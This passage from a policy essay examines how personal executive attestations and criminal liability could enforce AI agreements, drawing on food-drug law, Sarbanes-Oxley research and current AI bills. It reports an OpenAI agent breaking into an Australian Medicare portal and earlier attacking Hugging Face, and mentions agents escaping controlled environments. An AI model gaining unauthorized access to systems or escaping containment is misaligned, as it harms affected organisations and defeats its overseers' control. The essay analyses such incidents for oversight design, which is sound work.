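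Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the only justice to dissent in *Global-Tech*. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can believe that something is highly probable and still conclude that it is not so. He also objected that the Court seemed to be approving the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge, without having heard from criminal defense lawyers. In his view, juries can infer actual knowledge from the evidence used to show willful blindness, such as what Sham kept from his lawyer. If he is right, the doctrine may matter less at trial than it seems. Either way, prosecutors need evidence of what an executive believed, and there is very little of it when the executive has been careful.

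### Convicting an executive who did not know

Avoiding the truth does not protect an executive from conviction for some offenses under US food and drug law, because those offenses do not require knowledge. Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted its president, Dotterweich, of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although nobody claimed that he had known about the shipments. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Under what lawyers now call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of certain offenses because she had the authority to prevent a violation and did not.

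Under *Park*, executives have a duty to look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive who was "powerless" to prevent it has a defense. Acme had 874 stores and 16 warehouses, and the Court remarked that a president who could not control daily conditions in every store might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. A developer's large training clusters are probably more like the warehouses than the stores.

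Justice Frank Murphy made the fairness objection in his dissent in *Dotterweich*. He wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly impute it to somebody with no evil intention and no awareness of wrongdoing. If Congress wanted to punish such people, he argued, it had to say so clearly. In *Park*, Justice Potter Stewart objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict if Park was responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

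The majority in *Dotterweich* admitted that the law could cause hardship, but reasoned that the risk should fall on company officers, who can at least find out what their company is shipping, rather than on the helpless people who take the drugs. The Court added in *Park* that nobody has to accept a position of authority in a business that affects public health. Both arguments apply to AI about as well as to drugs, because the public cannot inspect a computing cluster.

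These arguments are much more persuasive when the penalty is small. Park paid a $50 fine on each of five counts. The statute then allowed up to one year in prison for a first violation, and up to three years if the violator meant to defraud or mislead. An AI law could copy this structure, with a light penalty for an executive who failed to prevent a violation and a long sentence for one who lied about it.

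Courts sometimes send executives to prison under the doctrine. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man knew about the contamination. But according to Food Safety News' *8th Circuit approves jail sentences for egg men in 2-1 ruling* (2016), the DeCosters had ignored earlier positive tests and knew their employees had bribed inspectors.

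Such cases are rare. Marler Blog's *Eighteen cases in forty years*, by a food-safety lawyer, counts only eighteen American prosecutions for food crimes of any kind over forty years. They may become rarer, because the White House's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order from May 2025, calls strict liability offenses in federal regulations "disfavored". The order does not apply to national security or defense, as Latham & Watkins point out, so it might not cover laws that carry out an AI agreement.

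### A breach that nobody at the company had noticed

Early on June 19, 2026 in Australia (still June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

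OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent did see aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI began looking for incidents like this after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Australian government had not noticed the breach either.

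Suppose the law had required an OpenAI executive to sign a statement on July 1 saying that no company agent had gained unauthorized access to a government system. The statement would have been false, but she would have been innocent under any standard short of strict liability. By July 31, after the Hugging Face attack, she would have known that the company's agents could break into other people's systems, and signing the same statement without first investigating might have been reckless. It would not have been willful blindness unless she thought a government breach was highly probable and tried not to find out.

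Sub-certification would not have helped in early July, because it collects what employees know, and apparently none of them knew. A forbidden training run is different because some person usually decides to start it, though that may change if AI agents begin to launch large experiments on their own.

For the same reason, a duty to question the staff would have achieved nothing. But OpenAI had records from which its reviewers could reconstruct the breach, so the law would have had to require the executive to have those records searched before she signed. The August review shows that such a search is possible, though it may take weeks. A law could allow for this by setting the signing date a month or two after the period covered by the attestation.

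She could also have had to certify a control, for example that the company searches the records of every agent with internet access within 30 days for signs of a break-in. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review, which suggests that it had no such routine or that the routine missed this case. If it had no routine, the executive could have learned this in July by asking one question, and she could not have signed honestly. A law modeled on *Park* might make her liable even without an attestation. If the company had chosen to run the agent without its usual safeguards, she would find it hard to argue that it was powerless to prevent the breach. Prison would still be out of proportion to the harm.

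None of these duties would have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner once it knew. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, at least 29 days after its security team recorded the breach, and used an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A signer would therefore also need a duty to correct an earlier attestation within a fixed number of days after the security team records an incident. If the deadline ran from the day the signer heard about it, her staff would have a reason to tell her late.

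## Do personal certifications change behavior?

A duty to search the records or correct an earlier statement is useful only if executives behave differently because they have to sign. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where personal certifications have existed long enough for economists to study them.

### How investors reacted to the 2002 order

The SEC's order of June 2002 required executives at the 947 largest public companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline was August 14 for nearly 700 of the companies. To study the order, economists estimated how each company's share price usually moved with the market, then checked for an unusual movement (an "abnormal return") on the day its executives signed.

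*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined 688 companies and found that stock prices did not move abnormally when executives certified, or on August 15 at the companies whose executives had not certified. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told his employer, Florida State University (2007). This is plausible because nearly all the companies that failed to certify were in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicized accounting problems, according to *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005).

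Other researchers did find a reaction:

- In a study with David Lont, Griffin (2003) found that share prices moved more than usual, up or down, around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and each company's first certification.
- Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that the shares of companies that certified by the deadline rose on average. The rise was larger at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively or used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.
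- Hirtle studied 40 companies that own banks and estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85 to 1 percent in total. The reaction on the day of signing was statistically significant only at banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures settled investors' doubts about the rest.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Griffin measured the average size of price movements, regardless of direction. If half the companies gain 1 percent and half lose 1 percent, that average is 1 percent, although the average return is zero. He also objected that Bhattacharya and his coauthors had not allowed for companies that announced earnings on the same days, and that they had included the days around certification in their baseline, which makes unusual movements harder to detect. But Griffin's result does not show that investors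 trusted the accounts more. He thought prices swung because investors were unsure what the new rules would cost.

The choice of companies matters too. Outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth, so they may learn something from a banker's oath that they would not learn from a retailer's. An average over all 688 companies could hide such an effect. This does not fully explain the conflicting results, because Chang and colleagues also looked beyond banks and found a positive average. *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) also found a positive average at 816 companies that certified in the correct form. However, only five companies in its sample said that they could not certify, too few for a useful comparison.

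None of these studies measures whether executives became more honest. The certified reports covered periods that were mostly over, and share prices reflect only what investors believe. HealthSouth's finance chief certified false company accounts on the day of the deadline.

Signatures seem to have mattered more at companies that outsiders found hard to judge. This is the most useful hint for an AI agreement, because an AI developer's computing clusters are also hard for outsiders to judge. A verifier might also learn more from a missing signature than investors did in 2002, because those investors had already read about the troubled companies in the newspaper.

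### What happened to the accounts

A more direct test is whether companies manipulated their profits less after 2002. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) looked for two kinds of manipulation in 87,217 yearly observations of 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005.

One way to manipulate profit is through accounting estimates. A company that sells on credit records the revenue at once and estimates how many customers will never pay, so a low estimate raises this year's profit. A company's accruals are the gap between its profit and the cash its operations bring in. For each industry and year, Cohen and colleagues predicted normal accruals from changes in revenue and the value of property and equipment. They treated the difference between a company's actual and predicted accruals as a sign of manipulation. The measure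 is rough, since more than half of the 12 companies they examined with very large differences had written down assets or paid for a restructuring, which may have been honest.

The other kind uses real business decisions. Managers can cut research or advertising, offer discounts to bring sales forward, or make more goods than they need, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each one.

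Manipulation through estimates had been growing for years. In 2000 and 2001 it was above its long-run trend by 2.7 percent of a company's assets, and from 2002 to 2005 it was 1.5 percent below. At companies that had barely avoided reporting a loss, and so had an obvious motive to cheat, suspicious accruals fell from 7.3 to 5.2 percent of assets. Manipulation through business decisions rose after the Act. Both changes in the full sample were small, about a tenth of the standard deviation across companies.

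The likely explanation is that auditors and regulators question accounting estimates more readily than a decision to advertise less. An executive who cuts research to reach a profit target can still honestly certify that the accounts are accurate. Shareholders may be worse off than before, because the company has given up something of real value to report the same profit.

An AI attestation would encourage a similar response. A company limited to 10^24 FLOP per training run could do several runs of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and try to combine the results. Its chief executive could then truthfully certify that no run exceeded the limit, unless the agreement counted linked runs as one.

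Later work makes the shift look less certain. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some analytical choices. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* reports that manipulation through business decisions also fell, and that manipulation through estimates later returned to its old level. If so, the new rules may have deterred executives only temporarily.

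Even if the fall was real, nobody can say how much of it was due to certification. The same Act created a regulator for auditors, stopped them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, protected whistleblowers and made executives repay bonuses. Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, and executives' arrests were all over the newspapers. Certification and these other changes reached every US public company at about the same time, so there was no similar group without certification to compare them with. Cohen and colleagues decline to attribute the fall even to the Act as a whole.

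When certification is voluntary, researchers can compare companies whose executives sign with those whose executives don't, but the comparison is biased. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) finds that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their profits. Honest executives have the least to fear from signing, so they would probably volunteer more often even if the signature changed nothing. The same bias would affect comparisons between AI developers that attest voluntarily and those that don't.

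### The UK Senior Managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. (The "certification" in its name is an employer's yearly confirmation that certain staff are fit for their jobs. It is not an attestation about what the firm has done.)

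Each senior manager has a written statement of what she is responsible for, such as the firm's technology, so regulators know whom to ask when something goes wrong. She must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under control and within the rules, and to supervise anyone she delegates to. Regulators can fine or ban her over a breach she did not know about, but they have to prove that she failed to take those steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken the steps, but abandoned the idea before it took effect.

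The Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed its own rules in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), which surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers. Among those that answered, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said the regime had changed behavior in the industry for the better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than a tenth of the institutions under the regime. The bigger problem is that the regulator ran the survey, since few managers would want to tell it that its rules had achieved nothing. The regulator itself advised some caution about the answers.

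An independent survey is more convincing. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose modestly, from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019, but again there was no comparison group.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also looked at what firms had done, but this evidence is weaker. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut bonuses, but the data did not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and it received 16 such reports in about four and a half years, for roughly 7,850 senior posts. It had never formally rejected a candidate for one of those posts, although firms withdrew 98 applications in one year, perhaps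 after hearing that rejection was likely.

Few individuals have paid a penalty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which shares responsibility for the regime, had opened 34 investigations by about 2020 and completed one successful enforcement action, according to Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

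A later case is closer to the situations an AI agreement would have to cover. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts afterwards. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready, without checking them well enough. An executive who passes on her engineers' sub-certifications without checking them would be in much the same position.

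The other case also involved Staley. Barclays had sent the FCA a letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the FCA decided that Staley had recklessly approved misleading statements in it. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million. The regulator was able to punish an executive over a misleading statement to the authorities without meeting the criminal standard of proof. An AI agreement could also use bans, and executives might fear losing their careers more than a prison sentence they never expect to serve.

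HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) aimed to reduce the regime's burden on firms without lowering standards. It proposed removing the yearly fitness checks on less senior staff from the legislation so that regulators could design something lighter, and the regulators planned their own first changes for 2026. The proposals kept the personal duty on senior managers, which suggests that firms mostly objected to the paperwork. An AI agreement could avoid some of that paperwork by naming fewer people.

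### Does it matter where people sign?

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, because signing reminds them of their ethics. For several years, this seemed to be a free way to make signatures work better.

In one of the paper's laboratory experiments, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the top of the form, 37 percent exaggerated their scores, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom and 64 percent of those who signed nothing. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 policies at an American car insurer, whose customers could save money by understating how far they drove. Customers who signed at the top reported about 10 percent more miles than those who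 signed at the bottom. Government agencies began to move the signature lines on their forms.

In 2020 the same researchers, with two new colleagues, reported that they could not reproduce the result. Five new experiments with 4,559 people and a repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235 found no effect. They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which should not happen if the forms were assigned at random. They published the data so that others could examine it.

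In August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly made up much of the insurance data. In the file, about as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000, a pattern that real drivers would not produce. The journal retracted the paper the next month. In 2023 Data Colada argued that somebody had tampered with the laboratory data as well. The researchers who supplied the two data sets both denied falsifying them.

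The failed replication leaves open whether signing has any effect, because nearly all of these experiments compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom. The participants also stood to gain a few dollars and risked nothing by lying, whereas an executive who certifies a false report risks prison. But the failure does remove the best-known evidence that signing by itself makes people more honest. If attestations at AI developers work, it will probably be because signers fear the penalty or check the facts first.

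### Frauds that nobody counts

The obvious way to test whether executives fear the penalty is to count frauds before and after certification. The trouble is that a fraud which certification deterred leaves no record, and neither does a fraud that nobody found. Suppose that certification halves the number of frauds, and that the better records it requires double the chance of discovering each one:

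| | Before certification | After certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds committed | 100 | 50 |
| Share that somebody discovers | 20% | 40% |
| Frauds on record | 20 | 20 |

The rule has worked very well, but the count has not changed. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, since executives might have become more honest or better at hiding dishonesty.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally discovered. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. The estimate is based on the extra frauds that came to light at those companies.

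Random inspection is more reliable because it includes people whom nobody suspects. Americans sign their tax returns under penalty of perjury, and the Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of returns. It estimated that from 2014 to 2016 taxpayers misreported about 1 percent of their wages and about 55 percent of the kinds of income that hardly anyone else reports. Employers report wages separately and withhold tax from them, but the signature and the penalty are the same for both kinds of income. Some of the gap may be due to self-employed people differing from employees or making more honest mistakes, but it is so large that the threat of a perjury charge probably does little when signers expect nobody to check.

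A verifier could run the same test on AI developers. Each year it could pick a few attestations at random and inspect the clusters they cover as thoroughly as if it had received a tip.

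## What must AI executives swear to under current and proposed laws?

A verifier can spot-check attestations only if the law requires someone to sign them. California nearly required signed attestations from frontier developers in 2024, but the main AI safety laws since then have made the company, rather than its executives, responsible for telling the truth.

### The perjury dispute over SB 1047

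SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. Early versions provided for two kinds of statement under penalty of perjury, both addressed to a new state agency:

- Each year, the chief technology officer or somebody more senior would certify that the company had complied with the bill's safety requirements.
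- A developer that wanted an exemption from most of those requirements could certify that it had reasonably ruled out dangerous capabilities in its model, and give its grounds.

In California, perjury carries up to four years in prison. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, argued in a June 2024 letter that software developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their work. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so nobody would go to prison for an honest mistake.

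Wiener was mostly right, but California's perjury law also covers a person who flatly states something she does not know to be true. An executive who swore that a model had no dangerous capabilities, when tests had not settled the question, would have had some reason to worry. The bill's wording reduced that risk. If she swore only that the company had reasonably excluded such capabilities, and listed the tests it relied on, her statement could be true even if the tests had missed something. The yearly certification was more awkward. The bill required reasonable precautions, among other things, so an officer who certified compliance would have been swearing to a legal judgment about what was reasonable.

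In August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury penalty and the new agency from the bill. The amended bill had no criminal penalties, but it would still have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to submit a yearly signed statement of compliance to the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

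The dispute was about prison, but the final bill also required the signing officer to describe how she had verified compliance, including which materials she had reviewed. An AI agreement could copy this requirement, which is a "reasonable inquiry" clause that makes the officer document her inquiry. An executive who has listed the logs she read cannot later claim that she checked everything, and a verifier can use the list to see which clusters nobody looked at.

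### Laws that already apply

| Law | Who signs | What they state | Mental element | Maximum penalty | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No named person | The company's safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | None, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | $1 million per violation | The company |
| EU AI Act | No named person | Answers to the European Commission's requests for information | Intent or negligence | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company |
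| California's privacy regulations | A responsible executive | That the company assessed certain privacy risks and that its submission is true | Willfulness (perjury) | Four years in prison | The signer |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Nobody needs to sign | Anything material in a federal matter | Knowledge and willfulness | Five years in prison | Whoever lies |

SB 53 is Wiener's successor to SB 1047 and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, and it has stricter rules for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. This makes the company's own commitments legally binding, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI developers' staff.

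SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The word "misleading" covers statements that are literally true but deceptive, which *Bronston* held are not perjury. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone knew a statement was false, and sincere belief doesn't protect a company that had no reasonable grounds for what it told the public. This makes SB 53 much easier to enforce than section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley.

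The penalty is correspondingly light. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to qualify. The clause that sets the fine, which Kodama and Chen quote, covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

SB 53 already requires something close to a certification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary covers models the public hasn't seen, where a breach of a training limit would first show up. California could turn it into a personal attestation just by adding a signature and a penalty for the signer.

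New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the usual 15 days. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar. The RAISE Act's fines also apply to companies, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act allows far larger fines against companies. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, even through negligence. People authorized to represent the company have to supply the information, but the company alone is responsible for its accuracy. Shareholders therefore have a good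 reason to want accurate answers, but an executive who approved a misleading one pays none of the fine and may have left by the time the Commission finds out.

California adopted a perjury penalty a year after the fight over SB 1047, in privacy rules that took effect in January 2026. The rules apply to companies in any industry whose use of personal information creates significant privacy risks. These uses include selling the information, letting an automated system make important decisions about people (such as whom to hire), and using the information to train such a system or a facial recognition system. The companies must assess the risks and report to the state's privacy agency. The first reports, on assessments from 2026 and 2027, are due by April 1, 2028.

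An executive who is directly responsible for the assessments must declare under penalty of perjury that the information in the report is true. Many companies must also have a yearly cybersecurity audit, and an executive must certify that the audit is complete and that the company did not try to influence the auditor. The first of these certifications are due on the same date in 2028 for companies with more than $100 million in revenue, and in 2029 or 2030 for smaller ones.

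Executives at some AI developers will probably have to sign these declarations, which cover privacy and security but not catastrophic risk. The drafters avoided the problem that troubled SB 1047's critics by having the signer swear that the company did the assessment and reported it correctly, which she can check, rather than that its use of the data is safe. Nobody knows yet whether the declarations will improve the assessments.

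### Lying to the federal government

An American executive who lies about an AI model can already go to prison, even without having signed anything. The federal false-statement offense (section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code) covers making false statements, hiding a material fact by a trick, scheme or device, and making or using a document that the person knows contains a materially false statement.

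A false statement to the government can be a crime even if it is made voluntarily. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary process for frontier developers to share models with the government before release. Suppose an official asks during such a review how much computing power a model took, and the head of research knowingly gives half the true figure. If the figure matters to the review, she has probably committed a federal crime.

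She could also have declined to answer. Courts generally treat silence as concealment under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. An attestation requirement would create that duty, and section 1001 could then supply the penalty. Congress would only need to require executives to make attestations to a federal agency, without writing a new crime for false ones. Section 1001 does not normally cover a lie told only to California's Office of Emergency Services, because that is a state agency.

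### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, 2026, would set federal rules for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It provides for several signatures, but none by an executive of a developer.

Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The bill defines a large developer as one that, over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing assessment. At least every six months, a senior partner there would certify that the report is accurate and complete, and that the organization is qualified and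 has no conflicts of interest.

The required mental element changes from one document to the next:

| Document or act | Mental element | Maximum penalty | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published report on a new model | Knowledge | $1 million per violation per day | The developer |
| Yearly registration with the government | None stated | $10,000 per day | The developer |
| Reply to an outside assessment | None stated | $1 million per violation per day | The developer |
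| The outside assessment itself | Knowledge | Loss of its license | The verification organization |
| Breach of an emergency order | Willfulness | 10 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Any person |

The ban on false statements in the first row includes knowingly conveying "a false impression", so literal truth would not be a defense there either. But the ban applies only to the report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. The developer would also send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally, and the bill has no special penalty for lying in those summaries. Section 1001 would apply, but prosecutors would need to find a person who knew the statement was false. For an AI agreement, the internal summaries seem to need the stricter rule more, since a developer could train and use a forbidden model without ever releasing it.

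The only prison term in the bill is for disobeying an emergency order. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first, provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. The crime covers anyone who willfully breaches an order or willfully "directs, induces, or procures" a breach.

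Willfulness is usually hard to prove, but the order would make it easier because it has to name the model, describe the danger and the restrictions, and set a timeline for compliance. An executive who read the order and then told her engineers to keep using the model could hardly claim ignorance, much as Park could not ignore the FDA's letter about his warehouses. She also could not argue in an enforcement case that the final order was mistaken, because the bill would not let the court reconsider its validity there. The order would also bind any engineer who knew about it and helped the company breach it.

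The bill does not require anyone to confirm that the company has obeyed the order. If the order suspends internal use of a model from noon on March 3, the secretary needs to know whether use stopped then. An outside assessor might be able to check this at the very largest developers. At the others, the simplest remedy would be a signed statement from the executive in charge of the computing clusters, due the next day. This attestation would be unusually easy to write because the order already defines every term in it.

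The bill would also make it difficult for states to fill the gap, because it would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a co-sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a closely related statute, as targets of this ban. A state law that made executives swear to their company's handling of catastrophic risk would probably be barred too. California's privacy attestations would probably survive, because the bill exempts general laws that do not single out AI developers.

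ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September 2026 to speed up pending AI oversight bills, after AI agents escaped controlled environments. Congress had passed no such law by the end of that month.

### The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, and then require its approval for advanced models. Individuals who break the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face "the corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

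According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), the prison term would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, if they violate the law recklessly. The higher tier of section 906 carries the same maximum but requires prosecutors to prove willfulness.

There is good reason to use a recklessness standard here, because nobody can know for certain what a model will be able to do before the company has trained it. An executive could nearly always say that she didn't know it would be superintelligent, so a law that required knowledge might never convict anyone. Prosecutors could prove recklessness by showing that her researchers had warned her of a serious risk and that she had gone ahead.

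A 20-year penalty for recklessness is much harder to defend when it is unclear which systems are banned. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the banned systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. ExecutiveGov describes them as systems that are better than humans in most domains, or that could threaten or displace the federal government. An executive charged under either definition could raise Scrushy's vagueness argument. A limit on training compute would match the sponsors' fears less closely, but an executive would know when she had crossed it.

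The sponsors' announcement does not mention a certification by executives. In it, the sponsors complain that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but took no meaningful steps to back this up. Because the promises came from companies, no individual faced a penalty if a company broke one. A certification requirement could at least make a named person report each quarter whether the conditions for a pause had been met.

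The bill remains in committee. The Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some current employees at AI companies have endorsed the bill.

### The case for a Sarbanes-Oxley for AI

SB 53 already makes large developers produce most of the documents that an executive would certify. A Sarbanes-Oxley for AI could have the chief executive and the head of computing infrastructure sign three statements each quarter:

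1. The company followed its published framework, except in the cases listed.
2. The company logged every large training run, and the signers had the logging tested.
3. The signers told the board and the outside auditor about every serious failure they knew of.

These correspond roughly to items in the section 302 certification. The phrase "except in the cases listed" lets an executive sign truthfully when the company has fallen short. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the office that oversees the RAISE Act, already uses this approach for cybersecurity at banks and insurers. Each year, the firm's top executive and its head of information security sign either a certification that the firm materially complied or an acknowledgment that it did not, with a plan to fix the problem.

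A signature requirement would also affect what happens inside the company before anybody signs. Under SB 53, senior executives may never ask whether staff follow the framework. If the chief executive had to attest that they do, somebody would probably brief her on it before she signed.

Accounting rules existed long before executives had to certify that they had followed them, but AI safety has few comparable standards. The FRONTIER Act's central test, for example, is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Two honest experts could reach opposite answers about the same model, so it would be nearly impossible to prove that a statement on the question was false. The bill sensibly asks the outside assessor for a professional judgment on that question and limits the formal certification to matters such as whether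 the report is accurate and complete.

Executives could swear to their company's own framework instead, but that gives the company a reason to make the framework vague. A commitment like "We take appropriate steps to understand our models" is almost impossible to prove false, unlike "We test every model for biological weapons capabilities before internal use." The FRONTIER Act would help by having the government set minimum requirements within 180 days.

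An AI agreement based on a compute limit avoids most of the problem if it defines how to count compute. The FRONTIER Act counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute of the original training run, which would make it harder for a company to stay under a limit by splitting one run into several.

### Over-caution and fewer written warnings

Executives who fear prison may also become too careful. They might delay a harmless model, spend money on paperwork that protects only themselves, or refuse the job. The people most likely to refuse are perhaps those who would make the best signers, because they take the oath seriously.

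The effect of an executive's caution depends on how clear the legal limit is. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a nervous executive stops at 0.8 × 10^24, the company loses a little performance, with no loss to the other parties to the agreement. If the law punishes her for recklessly building something that might be superintelligent, she cannot tell how much caution is enough and may cancel work that nobody wanted to ban. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill might accept that, but the bill is a poor model for a law that is not meant to restrict ordinary AI development.

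Safety researchers worry about the effect on internal writing for a different reason. An engineer's email about missing logs can help the chief executive fix the problem, but prosecutors can use it as evidence if she doesn't. Once a written warning can make an otherwise innocent signer reckless, company lawyers may tell staff to raise concerns by phone. The law can punish someone for shredding a warning, but it can do very little if nobody wrote the warning down. The company's safety staff and any later investigators would then lack the record they need.

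The strength of this incentive depends on the mental state the crime requires. If it requires knowledge, only a fairly definite warning puts the signer at risk, but if it requires only recklessness, a speculative warning might be enough. Writing speculative warnings is a large part of the work of researchers who study catastrophic risk. This is a reason to apply the recklessness standard only to statements of plain fact, such as how much compute a run used, and to require knowledge for statements about what a model might be able to do.

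One part of SB 53 makes it harder for executives to keep warnings out of writing. A large developer must give employees who assess and manage risk a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company, and must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report. These updates create a written record that an executive cannot avoid by asking people to phone her. A certification law could go further by requiring the signer to list every such report from the quarter. Leaving out a warning she had received would then make the attestation false, while disclosing it would show that she had not hidden it.

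## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties reach individuals?

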